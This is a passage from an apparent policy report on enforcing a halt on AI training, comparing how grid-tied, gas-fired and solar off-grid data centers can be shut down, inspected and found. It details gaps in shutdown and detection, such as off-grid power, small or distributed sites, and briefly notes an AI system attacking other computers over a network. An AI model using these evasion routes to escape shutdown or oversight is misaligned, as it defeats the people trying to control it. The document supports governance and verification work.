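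It may not have that information. New Hampshire, Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah have passed laws that largely or entirely exempt isolated large loads from economic regulation by the state utility commission, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators. Air permits still list the generators, as Vantage's does, but don't necessarily include how much fuel is on site.

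### Cutting off the solar site

With no supplier to cut off, the solar site can run until its equipment fails, apart from interruptions in bad weather.

Disconnecting the panels at a solar-powered site would not shut it down immediately if charged batteries stayed connected. In Newkirk and colleagues' design, scaled to 100 MW, the panels cover nearly six square miles and the batteries hold about 2,100 MWh. A full charge would run the site for another 21 hours, or for three and a half days at a quarter of the load. It makes more sense to cut power at the buildings, where all of it passes through about thirty load centers on its way to the chips, as at any other 100 MW site.

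Outsiders may still control the site's network connection and water supply. Telecom companies could disconnect the cables, which would make it much harder for an AI system to attack other computers, but a training run inside the building could continue, and a satellite link might replace the cables. Cutting off the water would cause a site that relies on evaporative cooling to overheat, but would have little effect on one with a sealed cooling system. The Regulatory Assistance Project notes that the developer of one planned off-grid campus in Texas reportedly offered three times the market price for water rights to cool its facility. Both methods would also work at the grid-tied and gas-fired sites.

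| | Grid-tied, diesel backup | Islanded on pipeline gas | Islanded on solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut the supply from outside | The electric utility | The gas utility or pipeline company | Nobody |
| How long the site then runs | Minutes on batteries, then 12 hours or more on diesel | Up to nine minutes on a mile of gas pipe, then a day or more if it has diesel like Vantage's | Indefinitely, or 21 hours if someone disconnects the panels and the batteries are full |
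| Work on the premises | Lock out the diesel generators and open the breakers to the halls | The same, and lock out the turbines | Disconnect the batteries and panels from the halls |
| Who else loses supply | Nobody, if the site has its own feeds | Nobody, if the site has its own branch pipe; otherwise other gas users | Nobody |
| How an inspector knows it is off | Utility meter at zero and sealed generators | Gas meter at zero and sealed generators | Meters and seals inside the site |

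### When the operator refuses

Governments normally begin with penalties, which are too weak and slow for an emergency. New Jersey fined the operator of a data center in Vineland $1.1 million after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*). A 100 MW site that rents out 70,000 H100s at $2.40 an hour each, the price Newkirk and colleagues use, would earn $168,000 an hour, enough to cover that fine in less than seven hours.

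Permit disputes can also drag on while a company keeps building. The US Environmental Protection Agency ruled against xAI's treatment of its turbines as "non-road engines", a class of mobile equipment, and required it to seek proper permits. The civil rights organization NAACP sued over air pollution. xAI has still used gas turbines at its second site, according to Axios, and Elon Musk bought a mobile turbine company in July 2026. These cases are about pollution, and a court might act much faster on a shutdown order for a dangerous AI system. But an operator with its own generators can keep computing during the legal dispute unless somebody physically stops it.

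The remaining option is for police to enter the site. They would need a court order or emergency powers, and electricians who understand the site, because opening the wrong equipment under full load can kill. Turning off the generators one at a time would be slow; Vantage's site has 59, counting turbines and diesel units. A crew could cut power faster at the switchgear between the generators and the load centers, then wait a few minutes for any UPS batteries to run down. If the law had required a single labeled on-site disconnect, the crew wouldn't have to work out how to cut power during the emergency.

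The crew also has to make sure the site stays off after it leaves. Medium-voltage breakers usually slide out of their cabinets, so the authority could take them away, or it could post a guard. Otherwise a determined operator could restart the site within hours and resume training from the last checkpoint.

Once the police have to enter the site, the three versions are again much the same. The solar site may take longer to reach, because so much open land is usually far from a city, and its batteries need more care. But the hardest part is getting past the operator, and a building on the grid has doors and guards too. At the grid-tied and gas-fired sites, the authorities can also apply pressure by cutting the supply while the police prepare. The site then starts using up its diesel, and one without diesel may stop before anyone arrives.

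### Disturbance to other customers

An off-grid site might seem easier to stop in one respect, because no other customers depend on its generators. When a large load suddenly leaves the public grid, generation briefly exceeds demand, and frequency and voltage rise. If that could damage the grid, a utility might hesitate to obey a shutdown order.

Recorded events suggest that suddenly disconnecting one site would hardly disturb the grid. When 1,500 MW of demand dropped off in July 2024, the frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz for a few minutes and local voltage rose to 7 percent above normal. NERC found that neither reached a worrying level. When about 3,800 MW dropped off in Virginia in July 2026, the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, according to a presentation by PJM (2026). PJM says operators restored the balance within nine minutes, when the standards allow 30, and that there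 was no significant effect on reliability. If the effect is proportional, a sudden cut of 100 MW would raise the frequency by two or three thousandths of a hertz.

Cutting off many sites at once is riskier. Loudoun County's data centers can together draw more power than the load that dropped off the grid in July 2026. Shutting them all down suddenly could raise the voltage enough to disconnect sites that the order didn't cover, just as the first group to disconnect that day caused a second group to follow. A utility can avoid most of this risk by opening the breakers in stages over an hour or so. NERC warns that large loads returning all at once also strain the grid, so the utility would have to reconnect the sites in stages too.

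Large islanded gas-fired sites will find it nearly impossible to avoid using the same gas transmission lines as utilities, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project. Closing a valve on the site's own branch affects nobody else. But if the only convenient valve is on the shared line, closing it could cut off gas to homes and to the power plants that supply the public grid. Stopping an islanded site this way could cause a worse blackout than disconnecting a grid-tied one.

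Only the solar site is separate from both networks, but anyone who relies on a model running there would still lose the service when it stops. xAI's second site, for instance, sells computing to Google, so halting it might affect Google's customers even if the authority cut the power carefully.

### Checking that the site stays off

The utility's meter alone can't show that a grid-tied site has shut down, because a data center running on its own generators also draws no power from the grid. In July 2024, 1,260 MW of data centers left the grid for hours because they had moved to backup power. The meter becomes good evidence only after an inspector has sealed the generators or emptied their fuel tanks.

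At the gas-fired site, the inspector can check the gas meter and the diesel tanks. Neighbors of Vantage's site say they can hear the turbines inside their homes at all hours, so a restart would also be hard to hide from them. The solar site is quieter and has no supplier with a meter, so the inspector has to rely on evidence from inside the site, using seals on the switches and instruments on the cables between the batteries and the halls.

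*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checks that don't depend on the power source. Inspectors would visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to confirm that the chips stay there. Governments could start immediately because this needs no new technology, but they would need access to the building. Counting is important in a long halt because an operator could leave the breakers open, truck the servers to another building and start again. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help because a shutdown involves many technicians who would know if somebody had reversed it.

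A complete shutdown is relatively easy to check, because the chips should use no power. Checking is much harder if the site is allowed to continue some work. Scher and Thiergart think that power use alone would be a poor guide to what the chips are doing if a government were trying to hide it. They suggest limiting the data that can flow between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still answer text questions but couldn't exchange enough data with the others to train a large model. This would let any of the three sites keep running a useful service during a ban on training, though inspectors would still need to watch the cables.

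### When a state refuses

If a government protects the site, other countries can't send police to shut it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival, and hope this prospect will deter such projects. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They doubt that a treaty would work without the threat of force, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

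Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spying and moves on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. Power plants that serve data centers are targets at both the cyberattack and physical attack stages. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since hackers could disrupt the cooling or power systems or make chips fail more often.

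A private power plant makes this threat more believable in one way. The plant serves only the data center, so disabling it wouldn't affect anyone else's supply, while disabling the public power stations behind a grid-tied site could black out a city. The plant's turbines could also be hard to replace, since new ones can take up to five to seven years to arrive, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project. The defending state might be able to use mobile generators or a new grid connection instead, and diesel could keep the chips running until those were ready.

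A solar site has no single power plant to hit. Attacking the batteries, control software, cooling or data halls would be easier than destroying square miles of panels. Off-grid solar could therefore push an attacker toward the buildings where people work. Hendrycks and colleagues advise putting large data centers far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. Sites that don't need a grid connection are well suited to this.

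Burying the site would give limited protection. Hackers and insiders could still interfere, and the power supply would remain partly exposed because turbines need air and an exhaust, and solar panels have to be on the surface. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would also take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. The larger doubt about the whole approach is political, because a state whose data center is attacked may retaliate even if the attack spares its public grid.

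A data center in orbit would be a solar-powered site that no inspector could visit. The operator could switch it off by radio, and the country that licensed it could order the operator to do so, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for supervising their companies' activities in space. If the operator refused, the government could close the ground stations within its territory. That would hinder communication with the data center, but its chips could keep running. Another country would have to try jamming, hacking or an anti-satellite weapon, which could leave dangerous debris. As of early 2026, orbital data centers were mostly small tests and plans. The American start-up Starcloud had launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025, Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX had applied for permission to launch up to a million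 data center satellites.

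## Finding sites that no utility serves

An authority can close a gas valve or send in the police only if it knows where a site is. If the site is on the grid, the local utility has an account, an address and a meter for it. An islanded site has no such records. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents could probably still be found through its heat, its months of construction and the sale of its chips, and a solar site of that size would be even easier to find than one on the grid. But for a site with 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, electricity records may be the best evidence available, and an islanded site doesn't have them.

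### What utilities can find

Utilities already find hidden loads much smaller than a data center. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) collects examples, mostly of cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than about 3.8 kW on average. A group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kW with cooling, about seven times that threshold.

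In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded. Theft fell by more than 80 percent, though new smart meters probably account for more of the drop than the comparison, which started late.

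AI chips in training also draw power unusually steadily. They run day and night, so their average demand is close to their peak, whereas most businesses close at night and average about half their peak. In one measured sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only 0.8 percent had an average above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month, and a national model of buildings contained almost none. Around 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Even if 0.8 percent of them had such steady demand, inspectors would have only about 7,500 to visit. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

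Some covert sites wouldn't stand out in the records, so inspectors would have to visit buildings at random. Parshall gives the example of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of Grok 4's, spread over 131 groups of 16 chips. About 235,000 American premises could house one of these groups. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years, inspectors would need:

235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ÷ 2 ≈ 2,650 visits a year

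A run a tenth as large needs only 13 groups, and the number of visits rises to about 24,000 because there are fewer groups to find. Both visit counts assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building. If they miss the chips on half of those visits, they need to make twice as many visits overall.

China's experience with cryptocurrency miners is less encouraging, even though its government controls the grid. During its crackdown in 2021, the national planning agency ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. It also barred small hydroelectric plants from supplying miners by direct line, an arrangement that would have kept the miners out of the grid's records. University of Cambridge data put China's share of Bitcoin mining at almost nothing in August 2021 and at 22 percent in September, which the university's researchers took as a sign of significant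 underground mining.

Searching electricity records also exposes innocent customers to police attention, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the Sacramento program. American law gives businesses less protection from such searches than it gives households.

None of these methods works on an off-grid site, because they all measure electricity in the utility's wires. Even the random inspections start from a list of premises that Parshall compiles based on their electricity use. Parshall leaves off-grid power to later research.

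A gas-fired site still has a supplier, which has records of its address and metered gas use. A 100 MW site is a very large customer, so an authority that asked gas companies for their largest new customers would recover much of the information it lost when the site left the grid. This would not work for a solar site, which has no fuel supplier.

### Evidence visible from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. Epoch AI expects almost every site to have a substation, because even those that start on their own power usually connect to the grid later. A permanently islanded site may lack a substation, but it has a power plant, which is larger. Analysts can recognize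 gas turbines from above by their exhaust stacks and air intakes, and a solar site by its panels.

An islanded gas site also gives off much more heat than a grid-tied one. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a 100 MW site on the grid releases about 100 MW. An islanded site with simple turbines, at 35 percent efficiency, releases nearly all the energy in its fuel:

100 MW ÷ 0.35 ≈ 286 MW

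Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using infrared satellites to find these sites within a year. A building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, while most buildings warm up and cool down. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-meter resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. This is good evidence that thermal images can show whether a known site is running, but SatVu already knew where the mine was.

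Exhaust gases can reveal a power plant too. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to measure pollution from the private gas plant that powers Colossus 2. After the turbines started, average nitrogen dioxide within 10 km rose by 50 percent. The researchers first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, 19 times the rate implied by its permit for permanent turbines. By August it had 69 temporary turbines, only 14 of which had equipment to remove these gases.

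Colossus 2 was close to the best case for this method. The plant is huge, and the researchers knew its location and could compare images from before and after it opened. If it had emitted the permitted 47 kg an hour, they could not have detected it. A smaller plant would probably go undetected even without pollution controls. At the rate Gauld and colleagues estimate, 100 MW of uncontrolled turbines would emit about 93 kg an hour, which is less than half the typical error in one of their two-week measurements.

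A large site may be easiest to detect while under construction, because clearing land and pouring foundations change a wide area over many months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

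The Federation also describes aerial photographs from spring 2025 that showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, when xAI had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. Private power plants can attract attention that a grid connection wouldn't, because neighbors object to the noise and pollution, and some hire planes to photograph the site.

But people already knew about the Ajman and Memphis sites. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings may appear too generic. Smaller ones can be in ordinary commercial or industrial buildings.

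### How Epoch AI measures a site

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. For example, after learning of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article, its researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany.

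The next step is to estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the units and measures their fans, then uses a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

"Computing power" here means the megawatts the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE (PUE at full capacity) of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

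One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most checks are less exact. When Epoch AI can compare the model's results with another figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the results are between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Errors at new sites could be larger than the comparisons suggest, because Epoch AI used the same reference figures to adjust the model. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can also ruin an estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, this mistake produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too high for a building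 of that size.

Permits reduce the uncertainty about these sites. Diesel generators and gas turbines normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes the address, the owner, blueprints and the capacity of each generator. Public records may therefore contain more detail about an off-grid gas site than about a site on the grid. A solar site without backup generators would not need an air quality permit, but it would usually need permission to build.

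For a halt, knowing that a site exists matters far more than knowing whether it uses 100 MW or 140 MW. When Epoch AI launched its *AI Data Centers* database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing. The database listed 75 sites in August 2026. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

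Epoch AI's map of data centers is the best public one, but it probably still leaves out about half of AI computing, even though most owners aren't trying to hide. It concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States and mostly opened since 2024, and Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. A government could do much better, since it can demand records from owners and buy more satellite images. But it would have no press release to lead it to a covert site.

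### Where the search breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how the enforcement of an international AI agreement changes as the computing needed to break it shrinks. They reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and divided the work into three sub-problems:

- "Preventing escape from the control regime" means making sure that monitored facilities don't break the rules.
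- "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means making sure that all new chips go to monitored facilities.
- "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing chips that are somewhere else.

For each of these, Koopmanschap and Barten looked for a breaking point, the size of facility at which the available methods stop working.

They expect monitoring to keep working as facilities get smaller, because inspectors, cameras and sensors check each chip wherever it is. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the whole building's power cut. Tracking new chips should also keep working, because so few companies can make them. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Secret chip factories might become practical if much simpler chips were enough to break the agreement, but the factories would still be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

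As sites get smaller, detection is the first thing to fail, because their cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large chillers, from a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. Such a site looks unusual, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

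The main test of satellite detection used a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the lower limit for satellite detection near 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

They acknowledge that this number rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Its success with real data centers also does not show how often it would wrongly flag other buildings, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

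The 10 MW figure looks optimistic, since the Federation has doubts about finding even large sites from scratch and Epoch AI's coverage has gaps below 100 MW. Part of the difference is that recognizing a data center in an image is a separate task from knowing which image to look at. A program that scanned every image automatically might remove the need to know where to look, but the Federation considers this mostly conceptual so far. For now, 10 MW is better understood as the size at which an analyst with the right image would probably recognize the site.

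More efficient chips will also allow more computing to fit below this line. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW before cooling, and a site with 10 MW of computing equipment could hold nearly 23,000.

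Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic than Parshall about electricity records. They think a 100 kW load would not stand out, because millions of American businesses use about as much and some, such as those with large refrigerators, also run day and night. Parshall has the better evidence, because the meter data show that very few buildings use power that steadily.

This disagreement doesn't matter for an islanded site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring fails for a site of any size if it generates its own power, and that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make such sites common. If hundreds of declared data centers have private gas plants, finding another plant won't be suspicious by itself, so an authority would need a list of the declared ones to check it against.

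### Following the chips and the people

A search can also start from the chips. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and that international inspectors check samples. These records don't depend on where the buyer gets electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many advanced AI chips could remain untraced. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave around a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s would need at least 1 GW of power, so they are very unlikely to go unnoticed at a single site,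 but they would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

If governments track all new chips from the factory, they need to find hidden existing chips only once, when the agreement begins. Off-grid power would then matter most for sites that already exist on that date. This is a reason to start recording chips and private power plants before any agreement.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellites a much smaller role. This RAND working paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

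- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as the chips' power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so having several would provide backup if one failed. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. They prefer to track computing rather than electricity, because electricity has many other uses. Under their plan, a site that left the grid would escape only a minor check.

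Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they separate checks on declared computing from the search for hidden data centers. They point out that a country wanting to cheat would exploit the part of the system least likely to catch it. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about where methods fail first, that part will usually be the search for hidden sites.

The first three layers seem less useful for that search. Features and sensors on registered chips could help show that those chips haven't gone to a secret site, but nobody can install a sensor on a chip they haven't found. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get around these layers until researchers make much more progress. The other three layers need less preparation because they rely on people, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

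A large site needs many such people. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so 10,000 chips would need about 625, or nearly two a day. Electricians and builders would also know about the site, and an off-grid site needs people to maintain its turbines, or its solar panels and batteries. Only one or two people might know what a 16-chip site is for.

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A site with 3,000 chips could therefore be large enough to break the rules they have in mind but too small for satellites to identify. Chip records and insiders are more useful than images for finding sites of that size.

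### From 100,000 chips to 16

The table compares on-grid and off-grid sites with the same amount of computing. It assumes 1 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent and uses Parshall's 26 kW as the upper figure for the smallest site. The land figures are scaled down from Newkirk and colleagues' design for southern California, which needs about 37 acres of panels per megawatt of load.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Solar land if islanded | What would reveal it on the grid | What would reveal it on off-grid solar |
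|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 5.8–8.7 square miles | Utility records and satellites | Satellites, more easily than on the grid |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 370–560 acres | Utility records and probably satellites | Satellites |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 37–56 acres | Utility records; probably not satellites | Satellites would show the panels, but perhaps not their purpose |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | 4–6 acres | Utility records, if Parshall is right; not satellites | Probably neither |
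| 16 | 16–26 kW | 0.6–1 acre | Utility records, if Parshall is right; not satellites | Neither |

For a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the building could cover about half an acre and the solar panels at least 370 acres. An analyst might overlook the building but could hardly miss the solar farm. Large solar farms are common, but they normally have a power line to carry the electricity away. A solar farm with no line to the grid, a big battery yard and a building with industrial cooling would be worth a visit.

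This advantage for the searcher shrinks as sites get smaller. The panels for 1,000 H100-equivalents would look like a small commercial solar farm, and an analyst would have to notice that it had no grid connection. The panels for 16 would cover less land than a football field. Nobody could inspect every installation of that size, and no utility would have a record of the steady electricity use that might otherwise have revealed the site.

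A gas-fired site falls in between. It needs far less land than a solar one, so it is harder to spot from above, but it produces exhaust and extra heat and usually has a gas account. For the largest sites, this evidence probably makes up for the missing electricity account, but for the smallest, a gas account would be much less informative than an electricity meter because many businesses burn gas for heating.

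All of this assumes that the owner makes no special effort to hide the site. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater sites are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, but that the risk is not zero.

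How much off-grid power weakens the search therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. If the limit is around 100,000 H100-equivalents, authorities lose one of several sources of evidence. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s. At that size, electricity records are the only method in the table with any chance of finding a site, so a group of chips powered off the grid could be found only through sales records or an informant.

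## Whether dangerous AI work needs large sites

The need to search for groups of 16 chips depends on what so few chips can do. Training a leading model from scratch still takes tens of thousands of chips, which require large sites even if a company splits the work among several. Running a finished model takes far fewer. One copy of a leading open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download) needs about 16 H100s and 16 to 24 kW, so a 1 MW site could run around 50 copies.

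Private power therefore affects a halt on training mainly at big sites that are hard to hide. Stopping the use of a model that has already spread would be very difficult even if every chip ran on grid power.

### Training across several large sites

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. At 1 to 1.5 kW per chip, they would draw 10 to 150 MW. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the largest runs well above 100 MW. It uses "distributed" for training that one company spreads over its own data centers, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community of owners contributes.

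The simplest way to split a training run across sites is by data. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of a batch of text, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then exchange and average these changes, called gradients, and update their copies before starting the next batch. The chips wait during this exchange, and slower links between sites make the wait longer.

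Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10 GW example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), 1.1 billion to a batch. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to work quickly:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

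100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

If each exchange takes under a quarter of a second, the run lasts at most 5 percent longer than it would at a single site. Distance is hardly a problem, since a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber. The amount of data is harder to manage, because neighboring sites would need a link with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

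Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers with fiber. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus when they can get enough power for one, because long links add points of failure and every extra site needs its own permits.

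Distributed training leads to more large sites rather than small ones. Even the smallest site in Epoch AI's example has 300 MW of power. An authority would have to stop 23 sites instead of one, and a utility couldn't shut them down by cutting grid power if each had its own gas plant. Cutting the fiber between sites would break up the joint run, but each site could probably continue alone from the last checkpoint, more slowly.

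### Training over the internet

Training on scattered small machines would be a bigger problem for a halt, but a typical home connection uploads only about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that using the simple method over such connections to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take around 5,000 years. The training needs 235,000 exchanges of data between machines, and each would take about eight days.

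Developers get around this by exchanging data less often and compressing it. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before the groups compare results, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of groups, because their copies drift apart. Going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so the run needs 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 groups would need:

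1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6 times as much computing as a single site

Communication also takes time. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, the machines alternated between working for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for 7, so they were idle for roughly a sixth of the run.

The largest distributed training runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. A newer run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is about a thousandth of what Grok 4's training used, and half the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. About 20 participants each contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Clark's *ImportAI 449*. If those chips need as much power as the ones in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, about 2.7 kW each with cooling, each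 participant used around 22 kW and the whole run around 430 kW. Clark thinks people would have been pleased with the resulting model in 2023 or 2024.

The computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because decentralized developers would have to find enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 1/25 of what Grok 4 needed. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as Bitcoin's has, could train a frontier model, but Epoch AI thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather that much computing this decade.

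Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, concludes that many more groups may be able to develop capable models, even if they never match the largest companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. Rahman concludes that small sites working together could cross existing and proposed compute thresholds, though at a higher cost than one large site. Rahman also concludes that chip registries, memory limits and inspections would make monitoring possible again.

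The projects so far have been public, and some were open to anyone. The organizers of a secret project would have to find chips without advertising, so the growth rate of public projects probably overstates how fast a secret one could grow.

Post-training is easier to spread across many sites than training from scratch. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, while a smaller group scored the answers and updated the model. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as the updates. It can be done with a version of the model that is a few steps old, so a slow connection matters much less. Somebody who starts from a downloaded model also avoids the most expensive part of the work. A rule that applies only to large sites would therefore miss more post-training than training from scratch.

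### How fast the computing requirement falls

The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls every year as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues assume it falls by a factor of three a year, but Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, a range that matters a great deal for planning a halt. The table starts from the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 and assumes, as before, that an H100 runs at half its peak speed.

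| Site | Time allowed | Operations possible | Reduction needed to match Grok 4 | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s (10–15 MW) | 100 days | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 times | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 H100s (1–1.5 MW) | 100 days | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 59 times | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 H100s (16–24 kW) | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 500 times | 5.7 | 1.5 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025. On the low estimate, a site with 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in early 2029. On the high estimate, it could already do so. In practice it would probably take longer, because the leading companies keep many of their best methods secret.

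The largest runs have meanwhile kept growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If only the newest and largest models are dangerous, dangerous training will stay at large sites as long as that growth continues. But if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, each year of progress will allow smaller sites to reach it. Nobody knows in advance where that level is, which is why Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence that they are running out of time.

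Restrictions on research could slow the fall, but Barnett expects them to be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The main risk would then come from running existing models.

### Running a finished model

The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte (TB), by Barnett's figure, which is small enough for a portable hard drive. To run at full speed, a model has to fit in the memory of its chips, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB):

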